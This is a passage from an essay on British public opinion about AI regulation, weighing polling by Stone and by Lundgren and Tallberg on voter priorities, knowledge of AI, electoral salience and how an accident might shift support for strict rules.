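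However, people do not agree to every restriction pollsters offer. Stone gave Britons six choices between protection and economic opportunity. On four of them, including copyright and child safety, three to seven times as many people chose protection as chose opportunity. But respondents were almost evenly divided on digital identity cards and on sharing health service data with technology companies. People answering without thinking should have given much the same answer each time.

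Ignorance about AI does not seem to explain support for regulation either. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people three factual questions about AI, including one whose answer was Anthropic, and those who got all three right supported regulation more than the rest.

It is harder to tell whether people care enough about AI regulation to base their vote on it. Stone found that supporters of regulation were more likely to vote than opponents, and that people who had abandoned Labour since 2024 were more worried about AI than those who had stayed. His conclusion that anxiety about AI is reshaping British elections goes too far, since the people who left may have done so over the cost of living and may worry about many things, including AI.

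His evidence on which arguments persuade people is more useful. Of those he tested, only the promise to rein in technology billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. These voters disagree about a great deal, but a shared suspicion of the companies' motives might lead them to support the same law.

Support that has little effect now could also matter much more after an accident. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear power, where people's views on regulation have shifted sharply in response to dramatic events. A government that has put off legislating might then have to pass a law within a few weeks, with the public already in favor of strict rules and little time to work out which ones would help.
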